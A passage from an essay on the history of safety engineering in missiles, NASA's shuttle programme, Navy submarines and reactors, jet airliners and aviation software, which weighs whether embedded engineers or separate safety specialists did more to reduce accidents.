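Leveson warns that such numbers can make people complacent, because they usually leave out design errors and bad management. She argues that anyone who knows enough about a design error to give it a probability should remove the error instead. Her argument is convincing for a mistake in a drawing but less so for dirty fuel, which engineers can reduce but not eliminate. A fault tree helps them decide what to work on in that case.

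### The military standard

In July 1969 the Department of Defense published MIL-STD-882, its first standard for system safety. It made system safety programmes mandatory (Smith, *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*, 2008). Its 24 pages (NPFC, *Standard Practice for System Safety*, 1969) covered aircraft, ships, vehicles, missiles and munitions, from the first concept to operational use. The department could impose the standard on contractors because it was their customer, much as the British government could require independent checks of its road bridges.

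The standard has since moved partly back towards ordinary engineers. Officials planning the current version asked for a method that people other than system safety professionals could use, according to a presentation published by NDIA, a defence industry association. The Department of Defense last amended the standard in September 2023. If a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only its definitions and general requirements are binding. In 2024 a working group was considering whether to revise the standard, replace parts of it or cancel it in favour of a non-government one, according to another NDIA presentation.

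### NASA before Challenger

In January 1967 a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a ground test. Congress then created an outside advisory panel and required NASA to set up separate safety offices. NASA hired Jerome Lederer to run safety, and he built a large programme modelled on the military's. Many of the same engineers and contractors worked on both programmes.

The programme shrank after the Moon landings. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) reports that some safety professionals blamed complacency, politics and budget cuts.

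On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The day before, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had discussed the launch by teleconference with Thiokol, which made the boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported, in a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

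NASA had few safety staff. At headquarters, one person spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware.

But lack of staff and rank does not explain everything that went wrong, and more independence alone would not have prevented all of it. On the first nine shuttle flights, only one O-ring in this type of joint showed a problem. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, more than half of the missions had such a problem. Marshall's quality staff had these figures and needed nobody's permission to put them together, but never did. Wiley Bunn, their director, later said that the data, properly assembled, "just jumps off the page". In 1983 the safety director at Johnson, another NASA centre, had submitted the rule change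 that ended Marshall's duty to report flight safety problems to the shuttle's managers.

### What the Columbia board found

The commission recommended a safety office that reported to the head of NASA and had direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority. In 1990, government auditors pointed out that safety staff at the centres still got most of their money from the programmes they oversaw.

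On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how the shuttle programme "bought" safety services from NASA's centres and so decided how much oversight it would get. One official at the Johnson Space Center held safety posts there, in the shuttle programme and at headquarters, and was supposed to assess his own work independently.

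Engineers studying the foam strike asked for photographs of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. Safety staff attended the important meetings but said little.

Exceptions to the shuttle's requirements had become routine. Its list of critical items included 4,222 possible failures that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. For 3,233 of them, or 77 percent, NASA had granted a waiver, which is formal permission to fly with a part that does not meet the requirements. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

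The board criticised NASA's safety staff for depending on the shuttle programme for money and information. It also criticised their isolation from mainstream engineering, since system safety engineers had too little contact with designers to influence the design. Moving the staff closer to the designers or further away would have eased one of these problems but worsened the other.

The board proposed moving some of the engineering as well, to an independent technical authority funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Its engineers would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, decide all requests for waivers, analyse hazards across the whole vehicle and verify that it was ready to launch. The shuttle manager, who had been able to approve waivers, would only be able to argue for them.

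NASA's own follow-up, *Organizational Structure*, stated that safety and engineering organisations across the agency lacked authority and independence. The shuttle's budget had also lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, according to *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), another part of the board's report. Experienced people had left, and a better reporting line would not have replaced them.

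### SUBSAFE after the Thresher

The board took much of its model from the Navy. On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, as many as it could without delaying the ship. It found that 14 percent were substandard, a rate that would mean more than 400 substandard joints in the whole submarine.

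Less than two months later, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme deliberately limited to keeping water out of submarines and getting them back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and reactors. For each part that matters to SUBSAFE's purpose, someone must sign a record of the material, the weld or the test. The Navy will not certify a submarine without these records, however good the work was.

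By 2003 three separate groups shared control:

- The technical authority set the requirements and decided on any exceptions.
- Programme managers handled cost and schedule and had to meet the requirements.
- The safety and quality office audited the shipyards, the fleet and headquarters.

A senior officer gave the final approval, but any of the three could halt certification until someone resolved the problem.

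Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men on board. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. NAVSEA, the command that runs SUBSAFE, has since repeated that no certified submarine has been lost.

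The comparison makes the programme look somewhat better than it should. Only three of the sixteen submarines sank after the Second World War, in 1949, 1958 and 1963. At the earlier average, the Navy would have lost about thirteen more by 2003. At the post-war rate it would have lost six or seven, which is still far more than the one it did lose. But the post-war rate rests on only three sinkings, including the one that prompted the programme, and none of these figures is adjusted for the number of submarines or their time at sea.

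The three-way separation also can't explain the whole record, because the safety and quality office became independent only in 1985. For the first 22 years, the credit belongs more to the written requirements, certification and audits, which all began in 1963. The Navy strengthened the office partly because it worried that standards were slipping. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat requirements as goals.

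### Naval Reactors and safety as everyone's job

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 to develop nuclear propulsion for warships. Its staff design the reactors, train the crews and oversee maintenance and disposal. Bowman, then its director, told Congress in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* (2003) that safety there was "mainstreamed" and did not belong to a separate department. He had once told equal-opportunity specialists that a good organisation would eventually put them out of their jobs.

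This resembles the arrangement that failed on Atlas, but Naval Reactors had a much stronger headquarters. About 380 people worked there, and about 50, including field representatives, reported directly to the director. The director personally interviewed and chose the technical staff, who then spent months studying nuclear engineering and visiting a working reactor. Section heads averaged more than 25 years in the programme. An engineer who designed a component might still be responsible for it years later, when it was at sea. Staff who disagreed with a proposed decision put their case to the director before he made it.

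The director served for eight years and held senior posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, so he was hard to overrule. Bowman said that his staff first decided which solutions were technically acceptable, only then considered cost and schedule, and asked for more time or money if they needed it.

Even so, Naval Reactors kept a small section of full-time safety analysts, which Bowman called "one last layer". They maintained the computer models, followed practice in civilian reactors and checked that their colleagues were not growing used to dangers.

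By 2003 the Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. If the true rate were one accident in 1,800 reactor-years, the chance of having no accidents in that time would be about 5 percent, so the true rate is probably lower. With 103 reactors, a rate of one in 1,800 would still mean an accident about every 17 years. The record is strong evidence of good engineering but weaker evidence that embedding safety caused the good record, since Naval Reactors also had excellent recruits, long careers and a customer willing to pay.

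### Marginal specialists and captured ones

Critics of separate safety departments worry partly that safety reviewers get involved too late. Leveson estimates that roughly 70 to 90 percent of safety-related design decisions are made in the early stages of a project. Reviewers who arrive late can do little except add alarms and guards to a finished design. OpenAI's Mark Chen made a similar case in 2026 for involving safety staff earlier.

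Separate safety staff also tend to know less than the people they check. The Columbia board described safety officials who could either approve the engineers' analysis without scrutiny or argue against people who almost always had more information. According to acolyer's summary of *The role of software in spacecraft accidents*, a 2004 paper by Leveson, safety staff are also often among the first to be cut when money is short.

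Critics of embedded safety staff worry about who sets the staff's deadlines. Kennedy Space Center had put its quality staff inside the directorate that prepared shuttles for launch, and the Columbia board feared that the staff would become too familiar with the work to judge it. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, so even a manager acting in good faith, with a launch date to meet, could easily see the next strike as a maintenance problem. The *Thresher*'s shipyard also limited its tests to avoid a delay.

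Research on safety professionals supports parts of both arguments. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that line managers' objectives took priority over safety professionals' advice. The professionals did a lot of administrative work, struggled to change physical conditions and often could not say what a task was meant to achieve.

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes activities meant to manage safety from the actual prevention of injury. It argues that much of this activity is a kind of performance, which may or may not protect anyone. NASA's hazard reports sometimes fitted that description. The Columbia board found many that relied on words such as "believed" or on the survival of earlier flights. SUBSAFE also produces a lot of paperwork, but each record refers to a particular piece of work,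 and a missing record can keep a submarine in port.

Safety professionals also struggle to combine friendly advice with the power to say no. *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2017), a review of earlier research, identified 25 factors that shape the role and four ways of dealing with others in the organisation: challenge, authority, influence and alliance. *Benefactor or burden* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2018), based on interviews at an energy company, found a tension between influencing people through relationships and using formal authority. Safety professionals who rely on managers' goodwill to hear about problems early may lose that goodwill if they block the managers' project.

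That tension is a reason to give the two jobs to different people, as SUBSAFE does, but the studies examined influence and daily work and did not compare accident rates under different arrangements. The random inspections in California are better evidence that outsiders can reduce injuries, but those inspectors worked for a regulator and could do more than advise.

The closest comparison in spaceflight is between Air Force launches, which the non-profit Aerospace Corporation independently verifies, and commercial launches. The Columbia board reported failure rates of 2.9 percent for the Air Force launches and 14.6 percent for the commercial ones. The board credited the verification with reducing engineering errors, but verification probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the rockets, budgets and customers may also have differed.

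The cases favour having both embedded and separate safety staff. Naval Reactors embedded safety more thoroughly than anyone and still wanted a separate check. NASA had separate safety offices, but they had neither the engineering skill to challenge the shuttle programme nor the power to stop it.

### Builders and specialists in missiles, spacecraft and submarines

Safety specialists did most of the formal diagnosis of failures. Investigators worked out why missiles exploded and shuttles broke up, and Watson and Mearns gave engineers a way to look for causes before an accident happened. Under the main-job rule, they count as specialists for that work. But engineers inside the shuttle programme saw the danger from the foam before *Columbia* was lost, and NASA's managers did not listen.

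Mainstream engineers supplied most of the physical fixes, such as the redesigned booster joint that allowed the shuttle to fly again 32 months after the Challenger accident. Safety specialists mainly contributed practices, including hazard analysis and SUBSAFE's certification rules.

Checking is harder to divide between mainstream engineers and safety specialists. SUBSAFE's auditors were safety specialists. At Naval Reactors, the people who built and maintained the reactors did most of the checking, supported by a few specialists. The Navy's technical authorities fit neither group neatly, because the same requirements determine whether a submarine works and whether it is safe.

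Governments, as customers and operators, got safety engineering adopted through contracts, military orders and, after the Apollo fire, an act of Congress. Its adoption did not always last. NASA had a strong safety programme by the end of the 1960s, but investigators recommended rebuilding it in 1986 and again in 2003.

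## Jet engines and airliners, 1949 to 2026

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, first flew in England in July 1949. Jets have since become so safe that people who expect ordinary engineering to make AI safe often cite them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, cites the turbojet. Engines support that view better than airliners as a whole do, because manufacturers did most of the work of making engines reliable. But many of the worst crashes involved aircraft with nothing mechanically wrong, and safety specialists did much more to prevent those.

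### How far the risk fell

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated the chance that a passenger boarding a scheduled flight, anywhere in the world, would die on it. Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* gives their results:

| Years | Risk of death per boarding | Deaths per million boardings |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | 2.9 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 1.3 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.77 |
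| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.37 |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 0.13 |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 0.07 |

Fatal accidents per flight fell in much the same way. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* gives a rate of more than 35 per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025, or about 0.11 per million departures. That is 60 percent below the previous decade's rate, which must have been about 0.27.

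For 2025 alone, Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives a rate of 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights, based on three in 35.2 million. Both manufacturers leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined its cause. Including it raises the 2025 rate to 0.11. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts propeller aircraft with turbine engines and reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025.

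The timing partly supports the mainstream engineers' case. The rate fell at least sevenfold in the 1960s, before airliners carried ground proximity warnings or airlines taught crews to work as teams. But the 1959 figure is based on very few flights, and the rate has fallen more than fortyfold since 1969.

### Making engines reliable

In the 1960s, according to SKYbrary's *Engine Failure During Takeoff*, crews had to shut down a jet engine in flight about 0.4 times per 1,000 hours, so each engine would be expected to fail about once a year. The rate for current engines is below 0.01. The engine maker CFM International reported a rate of 0.002 for an engine used on the Boeing 737 in *That's not something you see every day*.

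*American Airlines Experience With Turbojet/Turbofan Engines* (1962) reports that the airline's first jet engines benefited from long military service before they arrived. Passenger flights still exposed new problems, which the engineers traced and fixed, and the time between overhauls rose from 800 hours to 2,100. More problems appeared when the airline switched to turbofans, which ran hotter and used new materials.

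Some of the improvements came from efforts to make engines perform better. In the early 1980s, for example, Pratt & Whitney began using turbine blades made from a single crystal of metal in airliner engines. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and at high temperatures it tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between them. Single-crystal blades let an engine run hotter and burn less fuel, and they also lasted longer.

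Other improvements came from watching engines in service. Airlines tracked temperature, vibration and oil use to catch a failing engine early, and makers issued instructions for modifying engines already in use. In 1997 Pratt & Whitney was working through about 100 such instructions for one family of engines. Norris, an aviation journalist, reported that the shutdown rate for those engines had dropped by 43 percent in eight months.

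The most dangerous engine failures are those in which broken parts burst through the casing. The *CAAM3 report* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, compares three successive study periods, the last of them 2001 to 2012. Blades broke through the casing 385 times per 100 million departures in the first period, 148 times in the second and 27 in the third. The method behind these studies came from the manufacturers, whose trade association in 1991 offered the FAA a way to find and rank engine hazards.

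### The reward for reliability

The regulator had already given makers a strong reason to keep improving. American rules kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, which ruled out the most direct ocean routes. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency offered to extend the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and to 180 minutes in 1988. To qualify for 180 minutes, an aircraft-engine combination could have no more than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours.

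A simple calculation shows why this rate matters so much. Suppose a twin-engine aircraft flies for eight hours and is always within three hours of an airport. If each engine fails at a rate of r per hour, independently of the other, then:

chance of losing both engines = (2 × 8 × r) × (3 × r) = 48r²

At the 1960s rate, r is 0.0004 and the aircraft loses both engines about once in 130,000 flights. At the 1988 limit, r is 20 times lower, at 0.00002, and the aircraft loses both engines about once in 52 million flights, or 400 times less often.

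Before 1985 the FAA thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve. By 2007 the rate was 0.01 or lower, and the agency credited design changes and maintenance programmes that makers had introduced to stay under its limit. The makers supplied these remedies partly because the regulator measured the results and could withdraw a valuable permission.

Engines can fail together from a shared cause, just as the same dirt can jam two fuel valves. Between 2001 and 2012, modern turbofan airliners had 42 engine-related events in the FAA's two most serious classes. In 19 of them, the aircraft lost power in more than one engine. The causes included birds and empty fuel tanks, and better turbine blades would not have helped an engine that had no fuel.

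### The Comet investigation

The British airline BOAC began carrying passengers in Comets in May 1952. On January 10, 1954, one of them broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. BOAC stopped flying Comets while a committee that included the airline and the manufacturer looked for a cause. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause and recommended dozens of modifications. Flights resumed on March 23. On April 8, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

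The government then turned to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research centre at Farnborough. The director, Arnold Hall, had a complete Comet cabin put in a tank of water. His team pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split open from a crack at the corner of an opening. The Royal Navy had meanwhile recovered much of the Elba wreckage, which had a similar crack. Metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading, had destroyed the Elba aircraft after only 1,290 flights.

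De Havilland had tested for fatigue too, and its test section had lasted for about 18,000 cycles. But the company's engineers had earlier loaded the same section to twice its working pressure, which permanently stretched the metal at its most stressed points. This slowed crack growth there and made the cabin seem much more durable than it was. The engineers had misunderstood what the test measured, though they hadn't hidden the result, and a separate group discovered the mistake by testing an ordinary aircraft.

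Manufacturers on both sides of the Atlantic used the findings to build airliners with rounder windows and thicker skin. They also designed structures so that when one part cracks, its neighbours can carry the load, a safeguard the Silver Bridge lacked.

### How much better aircraft explain

Airbus credits much of the later improvement to technology, and divides jets into four generations to show it. The latest ten-year average for each generation fell from 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights for the first to 1.11, 0.14 and 0.04 for the next three. But these averages come from different periods, so the older aircraft also relied on older airports, training and air traffic control.

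The same problem affects a more specific claim about the fourth generation, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding certain limits, such as flying too slowly to stay in the air. Airbus' *Accident Rates* credits this protection with helping to cut fatal loss-of-control accidents by 91 percent compared with the third generation. The 737s that Boeing introduced in the late 1990s lack it, yet by Boeing's count their overall record is nearly the same as that of the original Airbus A320 family, which has it. For every million departures, both have had 0.07 to 0.08 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft. The A320 figure includes a decade before those 737s entered service, when flying was more dangerous, so the protection may still help. But it probably explains much less of the improvement than the comparison between generations suggests.

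### Bateman's warning device

For decades, pilots killed many people by flying working aircraft into hills or the sea, usually in cloud or darkness. In the late 1960s Don Bateman, an engineer at the American avionics company United Control, began developing a device to warn them. It measured the aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, and sounded an alarm if the ground was getting closer too quickly.

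On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA soon ordered airlines to fit ground proximity warning systems to large jets.

Early versions gave many false alarms, a fault that had led the *West Wind*'s engineer to disable his boiler guard in 1842. They also sensed only the ground directly below, so the alarm could come too late when a steep mountain lay ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines crew near Cali, Colombia, had about twelve seconds between the warning and the crash, which killed 159 people. By then Bateman's team was developing a version that compared the aircraft's position with a digital map of the world's terrain, partly based on Soviet maps, and could warn the crew about a minute ahead. The FAA required this type in stages from 2000.

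Airbus reports that third-generation jets have 87 percent fewer fatal terrain crashes per flight than second-generation jets. Better navigation displays explain some of the drop. Only one of the 31 fatal accidents Boeing counts from 2016 to 2025 was a terrain crash, so the danger has largely gone from modern jets.

Bateman's main job was preventing crashes, which makes him a safety specialist even though his employer sold the device for profit. He succeeded where Cadwallader Evans had failed on steamboats, partly because he kept reducing false alarms for decades. It also helped that his device left the pilot in control, whereas Evans's guard released steam whether or not the engineer agreed.

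### Errors in the cockpit

In the 1970s psychologists at NASA studied why competent pilots crashed. They found that many crews had failed to share out work, speak up or listen to one another. In a study published in 1979, H. P. Ruffell Smith had airline crews fly a simulated Boeing 747 and deal with an engine problem. Some crews made far more errors than others, and much of the difference came from how the captain used the rest of the crew.

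An accident at Portland, Oregon, in December 1978 had the same pattern. A United Airlines captain circled for about an hour while dealing with a landing gear problem. His crew mentioned the fuel but did not press the point, and the aircraft ran out. Ten people died. The NTSB recommended training captains to involve their crews, and other crew members to be more assertive. NASA brought airlines together to discuss the research in 1979, and United began a full course in 1981. This training became known as crew resource management, and the FAA required it at American airlines in the 1990s.

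The training's effect on accidents is hard to measure because almost every large airline adopted it, leaving few untrained crews for comparison, and fatal accidents were already rare. Later reviews found that pilots valued the courses and often worked together better in simulators, but the reviews could not show how many accidents the courses prevented.

Engineering failure and human error both contributed to the crash at Kegworth, England, in January 1989. A fan blade broke in one engine of a new Boeing 737, and the pilots shut down the other engine, which was working. Passengers and cabin staff had seen flames on the side of the damaged engine, but nobody told the pilots. The damaged engine then failed on approach, and 47 people died in a crash that a more reliable fan or a better-informed crew could have prevented.

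Independence helped accident boards look beyond the pilot and the machine. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and separated it fully from the Department of Transportation in 1975, partly because the department includes the FAA, which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. The NTSB could then criticise the FAA without answering to the same officials, though it cannot order anyone to act on its recommendations.

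The Dulles crash also showed that someone needed to collect warnings. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the TWA crew never heard about the incident. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the FAA, so that pilots could describe such mistakes to an agency that had no power to punish them.

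### Choosing remedies together

By the 1990s, investigators had produced more recommendations than airlines could adopt at once. In 1998 the FAA, NASA, manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to choose among the recommendations. The team aimed to cut the risk of death on American airlines by 80 percent within ten years.

One group of experts read accident reports, listed what had gone wrong at each step and proposed ways to prevent it. They scored each proposal on how well it would have worked in past accidents, how confident they were in it and how relevant it would be in future. A second group considered cost, technical difficulty and whether people would accept it. Members then agreed on a plan and on who would carry out each part. A simplified version of the reasoning is:

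risk removed = share of total risk × effectiveness × share of flights covered

If terrain crashes made up 25 percent of the risk, and a warning device prevented 80 percent of them on the 90 percent of flights that carried it, the device would remove 18 percent of the risk. The team could compare that figure with the device's cost and with other proposals. It also assigned each fatal accident to one main category and, according to Boeing, used these categories to check whether its measures were working.

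The team claimed an 83 percent reduction in the risk of death by 2008. The claim is difficult to test within the United States because there were so few crashes that a single one could change the rate sharply. Comparing regions avoids some of that problem. Boeing's figures give these fatal accidents per million departures, sorted by the airline's home country:

| Region | 1996–2005 | 2006–15 | 2016–25 |
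|---|---|---|---|
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Asia and Pacific | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Between the first two periods the rate fell by 43 percent in the team's own region, 46 percent in Europe and 71 percent in Asia and the Pacific. American airlines therefore don't seem to have improved unusually fast. The rate differs somewhat from the team's measure because it counts accidents instead of the risk of death and includes other countries. European and Asian airlines bought the same aircraft and warning systems, and European regulators worked with the team, so the team may have contributed to the declines in those regions too.

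Risk did fall, but nobody can say how much of the fall the team caused. Terrain warnings and crew training both began before 1998. The team probably did more to spread known remedies and put them in a sensible order than to discover new ones.

### Downer's explanation

The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that tests and calculations cannot establish that a complex machine is as reliable as an airliner has to be. Regulators ask makers to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Being 95 percent confident of that from experience alone would require about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. According to Boeing, the world's jets flew 78 million hours in 2025, and at that rate they would take 38 years to fly 3 billion. They have flown fewer than 2 billion hours since 1959.

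Engineers therefore rely on smaller tests and on models, and must judge whether these resemble real flight closely enough. The makers of the Comet and the makers of the engine involved in the Kegworth crash both judged wrongly. Leeham News' *Bjorn's Corner* explains that the engine's makers had used ground tests to show that the fan blades would not vibrate dangerously, and discovered the problem only after blades broke in service.

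Downer thinks airliners are reliable because their makers change designs slowly and fly them in enormous numbers. Most jets are variations on a basic design about seventy years old. Each flight tests that design again, each failure exposes a mistaken assumption, and makers correct it in the next model. Downer thinks tests and rules still matter, but they don't explain the record by themselves. A technology that changes quickly or exists in few copies cannot become reliable in the same way. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treats the panel that blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024 as ominous because it resulted from the kind of simple error the industry had largely eliminated.

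Airliners became safer even as their designs changed a great deal. Manufacturers introduced digital cockpits, computerised controls and much larger engines, and new models often had good safety records from the start. Earlier engines normally needed at least 250,000 hours of service before the FAA would approve them for long flights over oceans, but for the Boeing 777 the agency accepted a programme of analysis and testing instead. By Boeing's count, only two 777s had been destroyed in fatal accidents by the end of 2025, though that excludes two lost in 2014, one that disappeared and one that was shot down.

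Downer could answer that the 777's engineers had learned what to test from forty years of failures in similar aircraft. That seems right, but it also means experience can carry over to a fairly new design if engineers record it well. Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*, which Downer (2017) recommends in *Book Review*, adds that airlines learn from near misses as well as crashes. So slow change may be less essential than Downer suggests, as long as each new design shares enough with its predecessors.

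### What the industry learned from accidents

Some of this progress depended on having many failures that the industry, and often the passengers, could survive. Engines are the clearest case. *Statistics on Aircraft Gas Turbine Engine Rotor Failures* (Delucia, Salvino and Russo, 1987) reports 5,095 engine shutdowns in the American commercial fleet, including propeller aircraft, in 1981. Almost all of those aircraft landed safely on their remaining engines, so makers could take the broken engine apart and find out what had happened.

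Far more people died before airlines improved crew training and adopted terrain warnings. Researchers recognised the patterns only after many crashes, and they could learn from near misses instead only once pilots had a safe way to report them. Structural fatigue also continued to cause unexpected failures after the Comet. In 1988 an old Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its cabin roof over Hawaii. One flight attendant died, but the pilots landed with everyone else, and investigators learned from the damaged aircraft how small cracks could join up along a row of rivets.

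De Havilland could have found the Comet's flaw before 1952, without any deaths, by running the test that Hall's team later ran with a tank, a pump and an aircraft that was already flying. Better testing could have replaced those two crashes as a source of lessons, but not the 2,219 jet accidents since 1959, 645 of which were fatal.

### Who made jets safer

Manufacturers diagnosed most engine faults themselves, using data from airlines. Safety specialists (a government laboratory, NASA's psychologists and independent accident boards) diagnosed the Comet airliner's fatigue cracks and the failures of teamwork in cockpits.

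The remedies were similarly divided, with mainstream engineers designing better blades, stronger cabins and backup systems, and safety specialists supplying terrain warnings and crew training. Bateman's terrain warning device is the best example so far of a safety specialist inventing a machine that the whole industry kept.

Manufacturers did most of the checking of new designs, and regulators decided whether to accept the results. The FAA's engine limits added a continuing check based on how often engines failed in service.

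Airlines adopted reliable engines willingly because breakdowns are expensive. Terrain warnings and crew training spread more slowly until the FAA required them, although some airlines had started earlier. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team relied mainly on voluntary agreement. Its members agreed more easily because they had helped choose the remedies and because a crash at one airline could frighten passengers away from the others.

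## Aviation software, 1982 to 2026

Arnold Hall's team found the Comet's weakness by repeating the pressure changes of flight until the metal cracked. Engineers can't find flaws in flight software that way, because repeated use doesn't wear it out. This became a serious problem in the 1980s, as computers took over more of the flying. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilots' sidesticks send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces.

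Companies write and check aircraft software under a standard called DO-178. Very few accidents have come from code that departed from its specification. But in 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after their software did what Boeing had specified.

### Why testing cannot prove software safe

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli point out that software faults are design errors, present from the first day. A program that mishandles a certain combination of speed and height will do so every time that combination occurs. A second computer running the same program gives no protection, because it will fail in the same way.

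Nobody can predict exactly when a dangerous combination will arise, so engineers can still speak of a failure rate. The least testing that could begin to demonstrate the airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is:

1,000,000,000 hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 114,000 years

Even 1,000 computers running day and night would need more than a century, and 95 percent confidence would take about three times as long.

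Correcting errors as they appear doesn't shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program. Its chance of failing on each input was 0.98 after the first correction and 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a chance of about 0.000000000000003 to meet the strictest target they considered. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

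Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and use the answer most of the versions give. As with bridge checks, this works well only if the teams make unrelated mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, written separately by students, through a million tests. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, probably because the same parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

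In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the mathematician Bev Littlewood concluded that only fairly modest claims about software reliability can be justified scientifically. Engineers therefore have to gain confidence another way, by examining how a program was designed and built.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, show how evidence from testing and evidence from studying the design can work together. If engineers know only that a system has run for 10,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 10,000 is only about even. If they have also studied the design closely enough to be 95 percent confident that it has no faults, the same test supports a prediction of about 100,000 hours without failure. That might cover a small fleet's first year, and the experience from that year would support a prediction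 for the second.

This makes certification much more reasonable than the 114,000-year figure suggests. But the calculation depends on the 95 percent, which is a judgment about the quality of people's work.

### DO-178 and its levels

RTCA, an American body whose committees advise the FAA, published DO-178 in 1982. Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools, describes the early versions as prescriptive and focused on documents and tests. A 1985 revision suggested varying the amount of work according to the software's importance. In December 1992, RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, replaced it with DO-178B, a complete rewrite that set objectives and gave companies more freedom in how to meet them.

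The next committee worked on DO-178C from 2005 to 2011. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reports that the committee was told to keep it compatible with the previous version wherever possible, so it mostly clarified the text and added supplements on newer methods, such as mathematical proof. Regulators recognised DO-178C in 2013.

Members of these committees came from both industry and regulators, and some had a commercial interest in the result. LDRA's *DO-178C* says that the company's chief executive, Mike Hennell, was instrumental in adding objectives for measuring how thoroughly tests exercise the code. LDRA sells software that takes those measurements. As with the boiler manufacturers on the ASME committee, this interest doesn't show that the rule was bad.

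Before anyone applies DO-178, a separate safety assessment decides how much harm a software failure could do. That decision sets the software's level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | hazardous, with possible serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 |
| C | major, with a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
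| D | minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | no effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Published counts of the independent objectives in the last column differ. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists three more at each level from A to D, including 33 at Level A. Because the gap is constant, the tables probably differ on a few objectives that apply to all four levels. Both tables show 13 more independent objectives at Level B than at Level C, which matches the additions that Holloway and Graydon list. The older DO-178B had 66 objectives, 24 of them independent, according to Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development*.

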